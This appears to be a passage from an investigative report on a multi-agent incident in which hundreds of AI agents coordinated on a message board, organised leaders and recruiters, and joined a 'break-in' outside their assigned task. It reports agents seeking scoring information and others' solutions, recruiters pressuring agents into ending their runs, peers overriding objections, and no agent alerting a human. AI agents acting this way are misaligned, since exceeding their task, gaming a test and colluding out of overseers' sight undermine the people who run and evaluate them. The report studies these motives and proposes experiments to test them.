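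About 95 per cent of the agents that took part in the break-in were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent started the board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had found it and exchanged over a thousand messages. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

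The agents soon developed something like an organisation. The founder named itself after its task, and others used names that agents could address them by. Of roughly 63,000 text messages, almost 25,000 went to a particular recipient. Pieces of work had "owners", and agents could announce a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from interfering. When the owner of one shared piece of work fell silent, a teammate looked up how another agent had dealt with an earlier silence, announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. At other times the rules were a formality, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

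Habits also spread by imitation. An agent that found the board too crowded created a mailbox for messages addressed to it. Some hours later, another agent looked into a third agent's mailbox and then copied the idea, because a short list would be easier to read than the whole board. This is an ordinary kind of conformity, in which an agent adopts a practice because it works.

### One coordinator and its recruiters

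One agent became the board's main organiser. The founder, which had the same task, gave it a summary of the work so far, and it began to divide the work among other agents. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this organiser.

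The coordinator's behavior fits a practical motive better than the pursuit of rank. It believed it had spoiled its chance of passing, and it needed a solution it could not find alone. In its reasoning it complained about duplicated effort. When hundreds of agents moved to the break-in, other agents took the lead there, one of them after making an important breakthrough. The original coordinator sent them some assignments, then appeared to lose interest once the work turned out not to help with its own problem. If it had valued leadership for its own sake, it would probably have gone with the other agents.

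The board's research often needed agents to volunteer for experiments that could end their runs. The coordinator assigned recruiters, who looked for agents with little working budget left and talked them into volunteering. Some recruiters applied considerable pressure. One agent promised to run such an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent wrote in its reasoning that its gut was against running the experiment, "Yet continuity and fairness says go", and apparently ran it.

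Most of these agents had little to lose, because they were close to the end of their budgets or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. If an agent gives itself a 2 per cent chance of passing and thinks that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, going ahead gives up 0.02 expected passes of its own and adds three for the others. The sacrifice would be worth making even if the agent valued another's pass at a hundredth of its own (0.03 against 0.02). If the volunteers' estimates were similar, they needed only slight concern for the others.

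Agents with more at stake were more careful. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own shortly before finishing because it thought the risk to its task was too high. But at least one agent agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left. It believed it was already disqualified and that its prospects were perhaps near zero.

### Why over 90 per cent joined in

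On 11 July, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90 per cent of them joined the break-in. The share had been about 20 per cent until one agent showed that the first step worked. The evidence view predicts a jump at that moment, since a demonstrated success is a good reason to expect further success.

The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several:

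| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access that might be useful more generally | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, returning favours | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, the same model that about 5 per cent of the participants ran on. They warn that it tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint, so its summaries may make the agents' reasoning look kinder, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. This bias is more likely to affect the "helping peers" row than simple counts of messages.

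Several explanations remain open, and an agent could have acted on more than one:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| A shared goal | Nearly all wanted information that would help with their own task | Some left information for others that they would never use themselves |
| Messages taken as instructions | A quarter cited an assignment or division of labour | Many joined without one, and some delayed or vetoed requests |
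| Training to cooperate with other agents | They began cooperating within hours, with no prompt to do so | Nobody has tested it |
| Loyalty to the group | They wrote of "peers" and the "collective", and some gave up their runs | Most volunteers expected to fail anyway |

The shared goal explains the most, including the contrast with Moltbook, where agents interacted without a common problem to solve. The comparison is imperfect because the models, instructions and memories also differed. But a shared goal cannot explain everything on the board. One agent that was about to finish noted that a device for gathering information was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

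Training may explain such generosity. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though the investigation did not cover how they learned this. A model that has learned to collaborate could treat any group of agents as its team and the group's requests as its own work. It could then cooperate out of habit, without any wish to be accepted.

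Some evidence also supports the script view. "Collective", "swarm" and "permadeath", a video game term that one agent used for the end of a run, are familiar from science fiction and gaming, and stories about such groups usually include heroic sacrifices. A model placed among numbered agents might continue that kind of story. If so, playing the role had real consequences, because some of the agents did end their own runs.

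Even the clearest sacrifices are weak evidence that the agents wanted to belong. An agent can help others succeed without wanting their acceptance, and it can't enjoy its standing in the group after its run has ended. The agent that gave in to its recruiter mentioned obedience, fairness and the benefit to others, but not what they would think of it. The board had no rival group, so it is unknown whether the agents would have helped outsiders just as readily.

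Peer behaviour weakened the agents' objections. Many recognised that the break-in was outside their task, and a few held back. One agent noted that it was outside the task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Peers could also restrain them. An agent considering emailing a stranger asked the board for consent and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as improper. Both agents treated the group as an authority on what was allowed. None of the agents in the transcripts tried to alert a human.

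The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either, so the investigators could not change one feature of the board and see what happened. Researchers could try this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and has been released to the public by OpenAI. They could place copies of it on a harmless board where the other agents pursue a different goal, and ask for the same kind of sacrifice. Agents that help only because they share a goal should refuse, while agents trained to be good teammates should still agree. To test for a wish to belong, researchers could let some agents help anonymously and others under their own names. Only an agent that cares what the group thinks of it has a reason to help more when its name is attached.
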